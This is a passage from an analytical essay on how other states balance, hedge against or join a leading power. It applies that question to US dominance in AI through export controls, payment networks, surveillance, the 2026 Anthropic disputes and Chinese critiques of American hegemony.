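An American strategist could reply that governments, not the public, join coalitions. *In Search of Soft Power* (2012), by Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi, tests whether public opinion affects what governments do. It compares surveys of opinion on American foreign policy in 58 countries with what their governments did in 2003, when the United States wanted troops for Iraq, protection for Americans from the International Criminal Court, and votes in the UN General Assembly. It controls for "hard power", such as military and economic ties to the United States.

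Public opinion had a large effect on whether governments committed troops. Its effects on policy towards the court and on UN votes were statistically significant but small. Goldsmith and Horiuchi explain the difference by salience, arguing that leaders pay much more attention to public opinion on issues that voters care about.

The study covers one year, when the war in Iraq was an unusually prominent issue. A government can also defy public opinion for a while. Only 13 percent of Spaniards had a favourable view of the United States in March 2003, yet their government supported the war and later sent troops. It lost the election a year later, days after the Madrid bombings, and its successor brought the troops home.

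If salience matters this much, public distrust would hinder some parts of an AI coalition more than others. Few voters follow export controls on chipmaking equipment, so a government could probably match the American rules easily. Mutual defence, which Amodei also proposes, would be much harder to justify to people who think the United States ignores their interests.

### Whom people trust to regulate AI

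In the first months of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives these medians:

| | Trust, % | Do not trust, % |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 48 |
| China | 27 | 60 |

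Nine of the 25 countries belong to the European Union, but the EU also got 48 percent in the other 16. It makes few of the leading AI models and is best known in this field for its laws, so people may trust it because it regulates more, or because it has less power to abuse. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a coalition that gave the EU a real part in writing the rules would probably start with more public trust than one that Washington ran alone.

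The United States did better than China here, which supports the comparative claim. But Pew ran its survey before most of the decline in America's reputation, and people's general opinion of each power strongly influenced their answers, so the American figure may well be lower now. Newer figures are scarce, and Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2026 still used the 2025 results, according to dev.ua's *The world does not trust the US and China in regulating AI*. Age differences may also put the United States at a disadvantage, since IT-Online reports that in 19 countries younger adults trusted China to regulate AI more than older adults did.

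Pew also did not ask whether people would trust the United States with a commanding lead in AI, which takes more trust than expecting it to regulate AI effectively. Someone might expect American regulators to make chatbots safer and still not want the American military to have AI that nobody else could match.

Majorities in Israel, India, Kenya and Nigeria trusted the United States to regulate AI, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Yet The National (2025) lists Kenya and Nigeria, along with Indonesia and South Africa, among the countries where people were more likely to trust China. Many Kenyans and Nigerians must therefore trust both, so their governments could probably buy AI from either country without offending most voters.

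## Soft balancing and hedging against a leading state

The United States has been unpopular several times since 1991, but the other major powers have never formed a military alliance against it. This puzzles balance-of-power realists such as Waltz, who expected weaker states to arm or ally against the United States. Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would end unipolarity between 2000 and 2010.

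By 2004–05 the United States accounted for more than 47 percent of the world's military spending, according to T.V. Paul in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005). Paul, a political scientist at McGill University, found that China, France, Germany, India and Russia had neither allied against it nor greatly increased their own spending in response. (China's defence budget was growing by more than a tenth in most years, but from a low base.)

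In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne admitted that he and Waltz had been wrong to expect unipolarity to end quickly. They had overlooked that other powers also had reasons to side with the United States, that all the likely challengers had troubles at home, and that a state is harder to oppose once it is dominant than while it is still rising. He still thought the theory was right, and suggested that China's rise might be starting to confirm it.

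### Too strong to oppose, or not threatening enough?

William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead was too large to counterbalance. In a passage Layne quotes, he wrote that beyond a certain concentration of power, the strongest state makes "a counterbalance prohibitively costly". A coalition against the United States would have needed several major powers, each of which would have preferred to leave the effort to the others. Geography was a further obstacle, because the United States is an ocean away from China, Russia and Japan, which are close to one another. Any of them that armed heavily enough to worry Washington would have frightened its neighbours first.

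In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. In his account, a state seems threatening if it is strong, close by, armed for attack and apparently aggressive. Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States during the Cold War because the Soviet Union was nearer and looked more dangerous. Had they balanced against power alone, they should have sided with Moscow, since the American alliance was much richer than the Soviet one.

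Both explanations fit the 1990s, but they differ on what would lead other states to start balancing against the United States. Wohlforth would expect it once the power gap had narrowed enough, while Walt would expect it once the United States looked hostile, even if the gap stayed the same.

Paul is closer to Walt. He lists three reasons why the major powers did not fear an American conquest. Several had nuclear weapons. The United States had not armed separatists in China, India or Russia. And the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan had shown that even a superpower cannot occupy a hostile country for long. Paul thought the United States controlled important regions indirectly, by installing or supporting friendly governments, and he did not conclude that it was benign. The lack of an alliance against the United States is therefore weak evidence for Kagan's view that others welcomed its leadership.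 It shows that major powers did not expect an invasion, an assurance that Guatemala and Iraq did not have.

### Resistance without armies

Paul and the political scientist Robert Pape argued that the major powers had begun to resist by other means. Pape's *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005) defined soft balancing as measures that do not directly challenge American military superiority but use international institutions, economic policy and diplomacy to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies. As *China's Soft Balancing* (2012) summarizes them, his mechanisms include territorial denial, such as refusing to let foreign troops cross one's land, and entangling diplomacy, which uses multilateral institutions to make an attack look less legitimate.

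Paul expected other states to use soft balancing against a leading state when its conduct worries them but does not endanger their sovereignty, when it supplies economic and security benefits they could not get elsewhere, and when it cannot easily retaliate because their resistance is discreet or avoids a military challenge.

The standard examples of soft balancing come from the weeks before the invasion of Iraq. On 1 March 2003 a motion to let American troops attack Iraq from Turkey failed in the Turkish parliament, and an American division had to sail round to Kuwait. Later that month France, Germany and Russia helped deny the United States a second Security Council resolution. Paul argues that this had practical effects, because many potential allies then withheld troops and the United States needed help after the fighting.

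Soft balancing was less successful over Kosovo. Russia and China kept the Security Council from authorizing the war in 1999, but NATO went ahead because nearly all the other European governments, including Moscow's former allies, feared Milosevic more than they feared NATO. Russia then withdrew its military mission from Brussels and held exercises with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan, but neither step stopped the bombing.

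Pape warned that soft balancing could prepare the way for military balancing if George W. Bush kept waging preventive wars. He argued that the United States should therefore give up the systematic use of such wars.

### Balancing or bargaining?

Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied in *Waiting for Balancing* (2005) that much of this was ordinary diplomatic friction that long predated unipolarity. They thought most states had little reason to balance, because American policy after 2001 threatened only terrorists and a few hostile governments.

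Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) examined the cases in more detail in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*and argued that an act counts as balancing only if a government does it because American power threatens its security, and would not do it if the United States were weaker. Governments also obstruct the United States to make money, to deal with regional dangers, to win elections, or because they think a particular American policy is foolish.

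Turkey is the weakest case for soft balancing, because its parliament's rejection of the American request is hard to read as a national strategy for restraining the United States. The leaders of the governing party supported the request, and members voted 264 to 250 in favor. It fell three votes short because 19 members abstained and the rules required a majority of everyone present, which some members may not have known. The Turkish army and the main opposition party had expected the motion to pass and left the governing party to take the blame for it.

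In Germany, Gerhard Schröder was losing the 2002 election until he campaigned against war in Iraq. Russia stood to lose an oil contract worth about $12 billion and some $8 billion that Iraq owed it if Saddam fell. Putin joined the opposition only after France and Germany had agreed to lead it.

France is a stronger case of soft balancing, since Jacques Chirac said openly that he wanted a multipolar world. But according to Brooks and Wohlforth, France had readied an aircraft carrier and discussed sending 15,000 troops to Iraq, which makes no sense as an effort to contain American power. In January 2003 Chirac learned that Bush would invade regardless of what the weapons inspectors found. France proposed that the United States not seek a second Security Council resolution, in which case France would object to the war but not try to block it. Tony Blair needed the resolution for domestic reasons,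 so the public confrontation went ahead. France had also supported the bombing of Serbia in 1999 without the Council's approval, so it seems to have defended the Council's authority mainly when it disliked the war.

Brooks and Wohlforth suggest two ways to recognize real balancing. The act should promise to limit American power materially, and the government should be willing to give up something else it values to achieve this. They add that a state that is balancing should do less when the United States pulls back, while a state that wants influence or fears a neighbour may do more. They applied this to the European Union's plans for a joint military force, which they thought Europeans wanted in case Americans stayed out of the next Balkan war. Later events support them, because Europe rearmed in earnest only after Russia invaded Ukraine and Trump made American protection look doubtful.

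Brooks and Wohlforth's standard may be too strict. A French government that never expects to be attacked can still worry about one country deciding alone when to use force. That worry is about American power as well as Iraq. Brooks and Wohlforth would call the response long-term bargaining rather than soft balancing, but an American official would face much the same resistance either way.

Twenty years later, Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, conceded that early writers had used the term too loosely. They reserve it for deliberate and consistent efforts over time to restrain a threatening state and make its aggression look illegitimate. This excludes sanctions imposed only to punish or show disapproval, and seems to exclude the Turkish vote as well. A better example, which they take from Max Paul Friedman and Tom Long, is the campaign of Latin American governments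 between 1898 and 1936 to establish rules against American military intervention. Friedman and Long credit the campaign with a large change in American policy from the 1930s into the 1950s. But the campaign took more than three decades, and the CIA's operation in Guatemala showed that the United States could still intervene without sending its army.

### Hedging

Many governments hedge rather than resist the strongest state or join it (bandwagoning). Hedging means keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend on either. Evelyn Goh, writing about Southeast Asia in *Meeting the China Challenge* (2005), described it as a middle position for states that cannot settle on balancing, bandwagoning or neutrality, and want to avoid choosing one side at the obvious expense of the other.

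Kuik Cheng-Chwee's *The Essence of Hedging* (2008) defines hedging as pursuing several policies whose effects are meant to offset one another, in a situation where the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. Some of these policies, such as trade and joint institutions, benefit the state if relations with a rising power go well. Others, such as military ties with that power's rival, protect the state if relations go badly. A hedger accepts extra burdens to put off deciding who the threat is, which a balancer has already done, and whom to follow, which a bandwagoner has already done.

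Nearly every country trades with China and buys something from the United States, so the term "hedging" can easily become as loose as "soft balancing" was. Darren Lim and Zack Cooper argued in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015) that a state hedges only if its behaviour leaves real doubt about which side it would take in a security conflict. By that definition, Japan does not hedge, however much it sells to China.

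Malaysia provides an example from AI. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips for a national system. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, after an American official drew attention to it, and the trade ministry said the project belonged to a private company. Two months later Malaysia began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, as Washington wanted. The government may have been keeping a Chinese option open while reassuring the Americans, or the deputy minister may have promoted a local company's product without thinking about Washington.

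### What governments are doing about AI

Sovereign AI usually means models, chips or data centres that a country's own government or companies control. Two of Layne's terms help classify such projects. Economic prebalancing means trying to close the economic and technological gap with the hegemon first, to avoid provoking it with an early arms build-up. Layne thought China was doing this in 2006. Leash-slipping means that allies build up their own capabilities so they can act independently, even though they don't fear an attack by the hegemon. Layne meant military capabilities, but the term also fits an ally that worries about losing access to American software.

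| What happened | Nearest category | Commercial explanation |
|---|---|---|
| China told large companies in September 2025 to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market | Economic prebalancing | It protects Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers |
| The European Union announced a plan in February 2025 to raise €200 billion for AI | Leash-slipping | It subsidizes European companies and jobs |
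| South Korea set up a growth fund of 100 trillion won, which will help pay for Korean models | Hedging or leash-slipping | It is ordinary industrial policy |
| The United Arab Emirates built a model on Alibaba's Qwen and ran it on American chips | Hedging, with much closer ties to the United States | Qwen was good, free and easy to modify |
| India planned to host the Chinese model DeepSeek on Indian servers while buying American chips | Hedging | Both were the best value available |
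| Companies in many countries adopted Chinese open-weight models | None | The models are cheap |

China's order to its companies passes Brooks and Wohlforth's second test, because those companies gave up chips that Washington was willing to let them have. The order would be better evidence of balancing if Huawei had gained nothing from it.

The European plan is a weaker example of soft balancing. It includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and most of those chips would probably come from Nvidia. Europe would control the buildings but still need American permission to get the chips. The International Criminal Court is a smaller but clearer example. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never cut off the court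 itself. That autumn the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source system. The court has no software industry to subsidize, and switching is inconvenient, so fear of American power explains the decision better than commerce does.

Commerce explains most of the spread of Chinese models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites figures from Fortune showing that Chinese open models made up 41 percent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, a larger share than American ones. Recent Chinese models can reportedly do about 75 percent of the engineering tasks that one measurement company tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one programmer can download the same model many times. But the companies trying Chinese models include the American firms DoorDash and Airbnb, which have no reason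 to balance against the United States.

Governments' motives are harder to identify than companies' because governments may care about both price and independence. In the same week that India's technology minister welcomed DeepSeek onto Indian servers, the finance ministry told its staff not to use DeepSeek or ChatGPT on office computers. The ministry evidently distrusted foreign suppliers in general. A price change would help distinguish the two motives. If American companies gave away equally good models, a buyer who cared only about cost might drop the Chinese ones, whereas a hedging government would keep some as insurance.

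### Can countries in the middle gain influence?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that middle powers can gain influence over far stronger countries by running trusted audits, certification and other procedures for AI systems. Tran calls these middle powers technological swing states, meaning countries with real technical capacity that are not firmly committed to either the United States or China. People have to rely on such procedures because even developers cannot fully explain what large models do, and security concerns make governments and companies unwilling to disclose much about them.

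Tran describes three strategies. South Korea delays and hedges. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it depends on the United States for defence. When Washington restricted chipmaking equipment, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories, giving the companies time before they had to move any investment. Singapore aligns selectively, working with different powers on different subjects and offering its own AI governance framework as a model. India tries to change what the negotiations are about. At the G20 summit it hosted in 2023, it promoted development and inclusion alongside safety and security.

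South Korea's case shows the limits of this influence. The waivers depended on the American president, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling it might revoke them. Tran says Seoul responded by hedging further, but two of the examples, its favoured status under American export rules and its AI law, date from around January 2025. Washington also scrapped those export rules that May, before companies had to comply with them. By Lim and Cooper's definition, South Korea hardly hedges at all, because it is a treaty ally that hosts about 28,500 American troops.

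The paper also does not claim that these governments consciously chose their strategies, which makes its theory hard to separate from the commercial explanation. Samsung would have wanted permission to run its Chinese factories whether or not Seoul had a strategy, and Singapore profits from hosting everyone's data.

A trusted intermediary is still a useful idea, because neither Washington nor Beijing can easily check the other's promises about AI. Singapore might be able to inspect AI systems on behalf of both. But Tran's evidence is about Singapore's influence on rules and standards, and inspecting a superpower's military AI would require far more access than either government has been willing to give.

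### What a much larger lead would change

By Wohlforth's reasoning, a large enough lead in AI would make other states acquiesce, because resisting would do them great harm and achieve nothing. Walt's theory is less reassuring for the leader, because AI could increase a state's total power and its means of attack. It could also make distance matter less, since a cyberattack can cross an ocean as easily as a land border. The leader's intentions would have to look very good to offset these factors.

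The two theories may apply at different times. Suppose resisting the leader does other states 15 units of harm. The expected benefit of resisting is the chance that it works, times the chance that the leader would otherwise abuse its power, times the harm that abuse would do. The table uses invented figures for a leader that other states mostly trust (a 20 percent chance of abuse) and one they think is hostile (90 percent).

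| Stage | Chance that resistance works | Harm from abuse | Value of resisting a trusted leader | Value of resisting a hostile leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 50% | 50 | 5 | 22.5 |
| Large lead in sight but not yet won | 40% | 200 | 16 | 72 |
| Large lead won | 2% | 200 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

While the lead is small, other states resist only a leader they think is hostile, as Walt would expect. Once the lead is established, they resist nobody, as Wohlforth would expect. In between, the benefits of resisting even a trusted leader slightly outweigh the drawbacks, because the leader could do more harm than before and others can still stop it. Layne's point that a rising hegemon is easier to oppose than an established one supports the same conclusion. These figures are based on treating the other states as a single actor. If they acted separately, each would hope that another would do the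 resisting, so resistance would be less likely.

How states resist a leading power depends on what they fear. Paul and colleagues find that threats to a state's existence often lead to military balancing, while lesser threats lead to soft balancing. Paul argues that one of the main reasons Russia and China could tolerate American primacy was their nuclear weapons. If either came to believe that AI would let the United States destroy or block its nuclear forces, that reason would no longer hold, even if Fearon is right that the belief would be false.

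Countries without nuclear weapons would have fewer choices. States can hedge only if they have a second supplier and some doubt about which power will win. A commanding American lead would remove much of both. Amodei expects more states to join his coalition as its advantage grows. They may well join, but with no alternative they would accept a poor offer almost as readily as a generous one.

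## How the United States has used its technological lead

The United States has dominated international banking and the internet for decades, and other countries have had few alternatives to the networks it controls. Its conduct in both areas is the closest evidence of how it would use a similar lead in AI.

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how such a position gives a state power. Banks and websites save money by using the network that everyone else uses, so a few hubs carry most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs for commercial reasons, but a state with legal authority over one can read what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which a few guards could watch every inmate. The state can also cut someone off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Other users find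 it hard to leave because a new network is of little use until many others have joined it.

A state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub, so domestic institutions matter much more in this theory than in Mearsheimer's.

### Payments

SWIFT is a cooperative based in Belgium that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. In 1992 it refused an international body's request to search its records for money laundering. After 11 September 2001 the US Treasury subpoenaed the records, and SWIFT could hardly refuse, because it kept a copy in Virginia. The US government used them to trace terrorist money, in secret until the New York Times revealed the programme in 2006. Some Europeans protested, but Farrell and Newman found that the dominant coalition in EU politics quietly approved as long as the United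 States shared what it learned.

SWIFT has cut off Iranian banks twice. In 2012 a US Senate committee threatened SWIFT with sanctions, and the European Union, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, ordered it to disconnect the banks. In 2018, after Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement, the EU wanted the banks to stay connected, but SWIFT disconnected important ones under threat of American sanctions. The United States had overridden its allies on a matter of their own trade.

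### Surveillance of rivals and friends

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents about how the agency collected data from the internet. Under a programme called PRISM, the NSA could legally compel American technology companies to hand over foreigners' records. The agency also tapped the links Google used to move data between countries, without Google's knowledge. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us" because much of the world's traffic passed through American companies.

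The fight against terrorism explains much of this surveillance, but not the spying on allied leaders. In September 2013 Brazilian television reported that the NSA had intercepted President Dilma Rousseff's communications, and she called off a state visit to Washington. In October Der Spiegel reported that the agency had targeted Angela Merkel's mobile phone. The White House replied that it was not monitoring her calls and would not do so, but did not say whether it had in the past. The following January, Barack Obama promised not to monitor the leaders of close allies without a compelling national security purpose. The disclosures had therefore led to a concession, but the president still decided which countries were close allies and which purposes were compelling.

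American allies spied as well. German intelligence had picked up calls by Hillary Clinton and John Kerry, and Farrell and Newman note that European governments relied heavily on intelligence the United States shared with them. It is therefore hard to say that American intentions were worse than German ones. The United States collected far more because it could, and its targets included allies.

The United States also showed restraint with the internet. It rarely used its position to cut other countries off, and in 2016 it gave up its formal authority over the body that manages domain names. Farrell and Newman explain that Washington thought an open internet served both American companies and democracy abroad, and that it had few legal tools for directing those companies. This supports Ikenberry, since both domestic law and a wish for other countries' trust limited what the leading state did.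 American law restrains the government much less in AI, because export controls let it cut off access quickly.

### Chips

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as chips was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology. BIS extended the rules in December 2024 (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025).

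| Measure | What it denied China | What it did to friendly countries |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rules | Advanced AI chips and the tools to make them | Stopped foreign manufacturers that use American technology from making such chips for China |
| December 2024 rule | Fast memory for AI chips, and more tools | Covered equipment from South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore and Malaysia, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls |
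| January 2025 diffusion rule, never enforced | Ways around the earlier rules | Capped chip sales to most of the world |
| May 2025 guidance | Foreign customers for Huawei's AI chips | Warned that using those chips could break American law |
| November 2026 rule | Large amounts of computing power rented abroad | Made data centres everywhere check their customers, and required licences for shipments to five more countries |

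Keeping chips from China is compatible with benevolence towards everyone else if China would use them to threaten its neighbours. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the export controls in Biden's White House and now heads national security at Anthropic, made this case to the Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025). He said that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made about a hundred times as many of them. He also argued that Beijing deliberately channels commercial AI into its armed forces. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, but Taiwan and Japan have their own reasons to share his worry.

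The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* replies that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to the military, and that the controls take no account of what AI could do for medicine in China. Like Bauschard, it warns that the prospect of an American breakthrough could provoke Beijing into moving against Taiwan. The claim about military connections is too strong, since a Chinese arms maker presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's models in February 2025.

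The Trump administration has let Nvidia sell China chips that would help it catch up, in return for a share of the revenue. A government concerned only with security would not do this. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but that August it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chhabra urged the Senate on 2 December not to let China have the much stronger H200, and six days later Trump approved its sale for a 25 percent share. In November 2026 the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though few Chinese orders had come in.

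### What the controls asked of friends

The 2022 controls would have achieved little if Japanese and Dutch companies had kept selling chipmaking machines to China. Both governments introduced their own restrictions in 2023 under American pressure. Chhabra calls this coordination with allies, while The Cairo Review says that Washington dragged both countries in against their will and that they still resist some of its demands. Both descriptions are plausible, because the Dutch had their own security concerns but would probably not have gone as far without the pressure.

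The diffusion rule went further because it restricted what friendly countries could buy for themselves. It put 18 close allies and partners in a top tier with few limits, and China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes in a bottom tier. Most countries were in a middle tier, with a basic limit of about 50,000 advanced chips each until the end of 2027. This tier included 17 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland, one of NATO's biggest spenders on defence relative to its economy. The European Commission publicly objected that the United States was dividing the EU's members.

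Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export controls, reports that BIS scrapped the diffusion rule 48 hours before it was due to take effect in May 2025. According to O'Melveny (2025), a law firm, BIS said the rule suppressed innovation and hampered American diplomacy in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe. Allied complaints had therefore had some influence, though Nvidia had also lobbied against the rule. Trump was touring the Gulf that week and announcing AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Without published tiers, Washington could bargain with each government separately.

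On the same day, BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export controls, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. It argued that Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology. But a Malaysian company that bought a Chinese chip from a Chinese supplier would have broken American law without dealing with any American. BIS soon softened the wording to a warning about the risks.

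BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026 as part of a new rule that restricts other countries in different ways. BIS (2026) says that the new rule stops companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power in third countries. A data centre anywhere now needs an American licence to provide more than a set amount of computing power from advanced American chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. One of the EU's planned gigafactories would need permission from Washington to rent even 1 percent of its chips to such a company.

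The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Smuggling is a problem there. In 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips and were sent on to Malaysia. But Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor has to apply for one. Washington can supervise American companies more easily, which is a fair reason for the exemption, but the exemption also gives them an advantage in their customers' own countries.

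### An offer to join

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declares that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The next sentence, which the Turkish state broadcaster TRT World also quotes, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. "Dominance" here refers partly to market share. The plan proposes exporting American AI to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance". It also says that partners should adopt American export controls and should not sell China products that American companies are barred from selling there. If partners sell them anyway, the plan suggests using American jurisdiction over foreign-made goods, along with tariffs, to make them comply.

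Trump created the export programme by executive order the same day. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for particular countries, and the government supports the proposals it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Chhabra wants a package to consist of "American models running on American chips in American data centers". This could be valuable to a country with no advanced chips. It would also make that country dependent on American suppliers at every level, though less so if it could combine American chips with its own models.

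Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 and the Atlantic Council describes as a supply-chain coalition focused on AI, is the closest existing arrangement to Amodei's coalition. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia attended its first summit, and India joined in February 2026. The members promise to cooperate on minerals, chips and data centres, but the declaration is not binding and gives them no vote on American export rules. Eleven months after the summit, the United States put Singapore on its list of countries with a high risk of diversion. The listing may have been justified, but Singapore's membership in the coalition did not prevent it.

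### Access to the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to selected organizations because the model could find thousands of unknown software flaws. Frederick Kempe, the Atlantic Council's president, wrote that central bankers in Washington for that month's International Monetary Fund meetings brought up Mythos in private as often as slow growth. They had reason to worry, because banks everywhere run on similar software and Anthropic's choice of partners determined who could look for the flaws first. But wider access would have helped criminals too, and foreign banks benefit when the chosen organizations repair shared software.

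On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not quickly separate customers by nationality, so it switched the models off for all of them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

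Officials were apparently worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes Anthropic's reply that the government had offered only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". If the flaw was dangerous, stopping the model quickly would have protected people abroad too. But the order did not stop Americans from exploiting the flaw, and it applied equally to British engineers and Chinese intelligence officers. Even a short suspension shows foreign customers that Washington can cut off a service they depend on, without notice or a hearing.

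### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and said the agreement contained similar limits.

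The courts partly restrained the government. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures because they looked like punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate version of the designation while it considered the case. By June, according to LBC, the dispute was easing in parts of the government.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that American courts can protect a company from retaliation more readily than a company can restrain the government. The Pentagon could turn to another supplier, and Congress had not settled the matter by law. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have done little for foreigners. The company objected to surveillance at home but supported lawful intelligence work abroad, and it opposed fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models were too unreliable.

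The November chip rule raises another doubt about domestic checks. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law, but it then issued the rule without one.

### Cooperation that gives up little

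The United States has also led efforts open to all countries. On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. More than 120 countries, including China, sponsored it. The resolution asks governments to avoid AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law and to help poorer countries gain access to AI. It is not binding and does not cover military AI, so it did not reduce the American lead.

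Shared safety testing required more of Washington, because it let another government examine American models. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the United States hosted the first meeting of a network of these institutes, which included Kenya and Singapore but not China. In June 2025 the Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name and told it to resist burdensome foreign regulation. The change shows how much this kind of cooperation depends on who is president.

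The agreement with China is more surprising because it came from the administration that talks of dominance. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' almost identical announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Biden and Xi had made a similar agreement about nuclear weapons in 2024.

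An incident channel could prevent a war if one country's AI agents attacked the other without orders. Even a state that wanted to dominate China would want such a channel, so by Kydd's test the agreement is little evidence of American intentions. Bessent announced no way of checking whether a human was involved, and the word "major" could exclude smaller operations.

The new chip rule took effect on the day the leaders met. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Bessent said competition would not affect the agreement on military AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

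## Chinese critiques of American hegemony in AI

Just after Trump and Xi agreed to limit military AI, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead. Chinese critics have complained for years that the United States treats its own superiority as a condition of everyone's safety and cooperates only where it can stay ahead.

The Chinese government, the media it controls and Chinese scholars all criticize American hegemony in AI, but only the government's statements are policy. State newspapers are often ruder than diplomats, and officials can ignore them when they want a deal. Scholars cannot openly oppose the Communist Party, but they do disagree with one another. One of the best known thinks a dominant power could be benign.

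The usual Chinese word for hegemony, *baquan*, nearly always means bullying by a strong state, so "benevolent hegemony" sounds almost like a contradiction in Chinese. The United States accepted something close to this usage in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. It and China agreed that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region, and that both would oppose any other country, implicitly the Soviet Union, that did.

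### The government's case

The fullest official Chinese critique of American hegemony is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), which covers political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony. It came out four months after the first American controls on AI chips. In the technology chapter, the ministry argues that the United States uses monopoly and sanctions to hold back other countries' development. It cites American pressure on Japan's chip industry in the 1980s, the campaign against the telecoms company Huawei, and the lobbying of Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports. It also accuses Washington of putting "democracy" and "human rights" labels on technology to justify a blockade. The ministry mentions AI only in passing, but it would presumably make the same accusations against a coalition of democracies that denied China chips.

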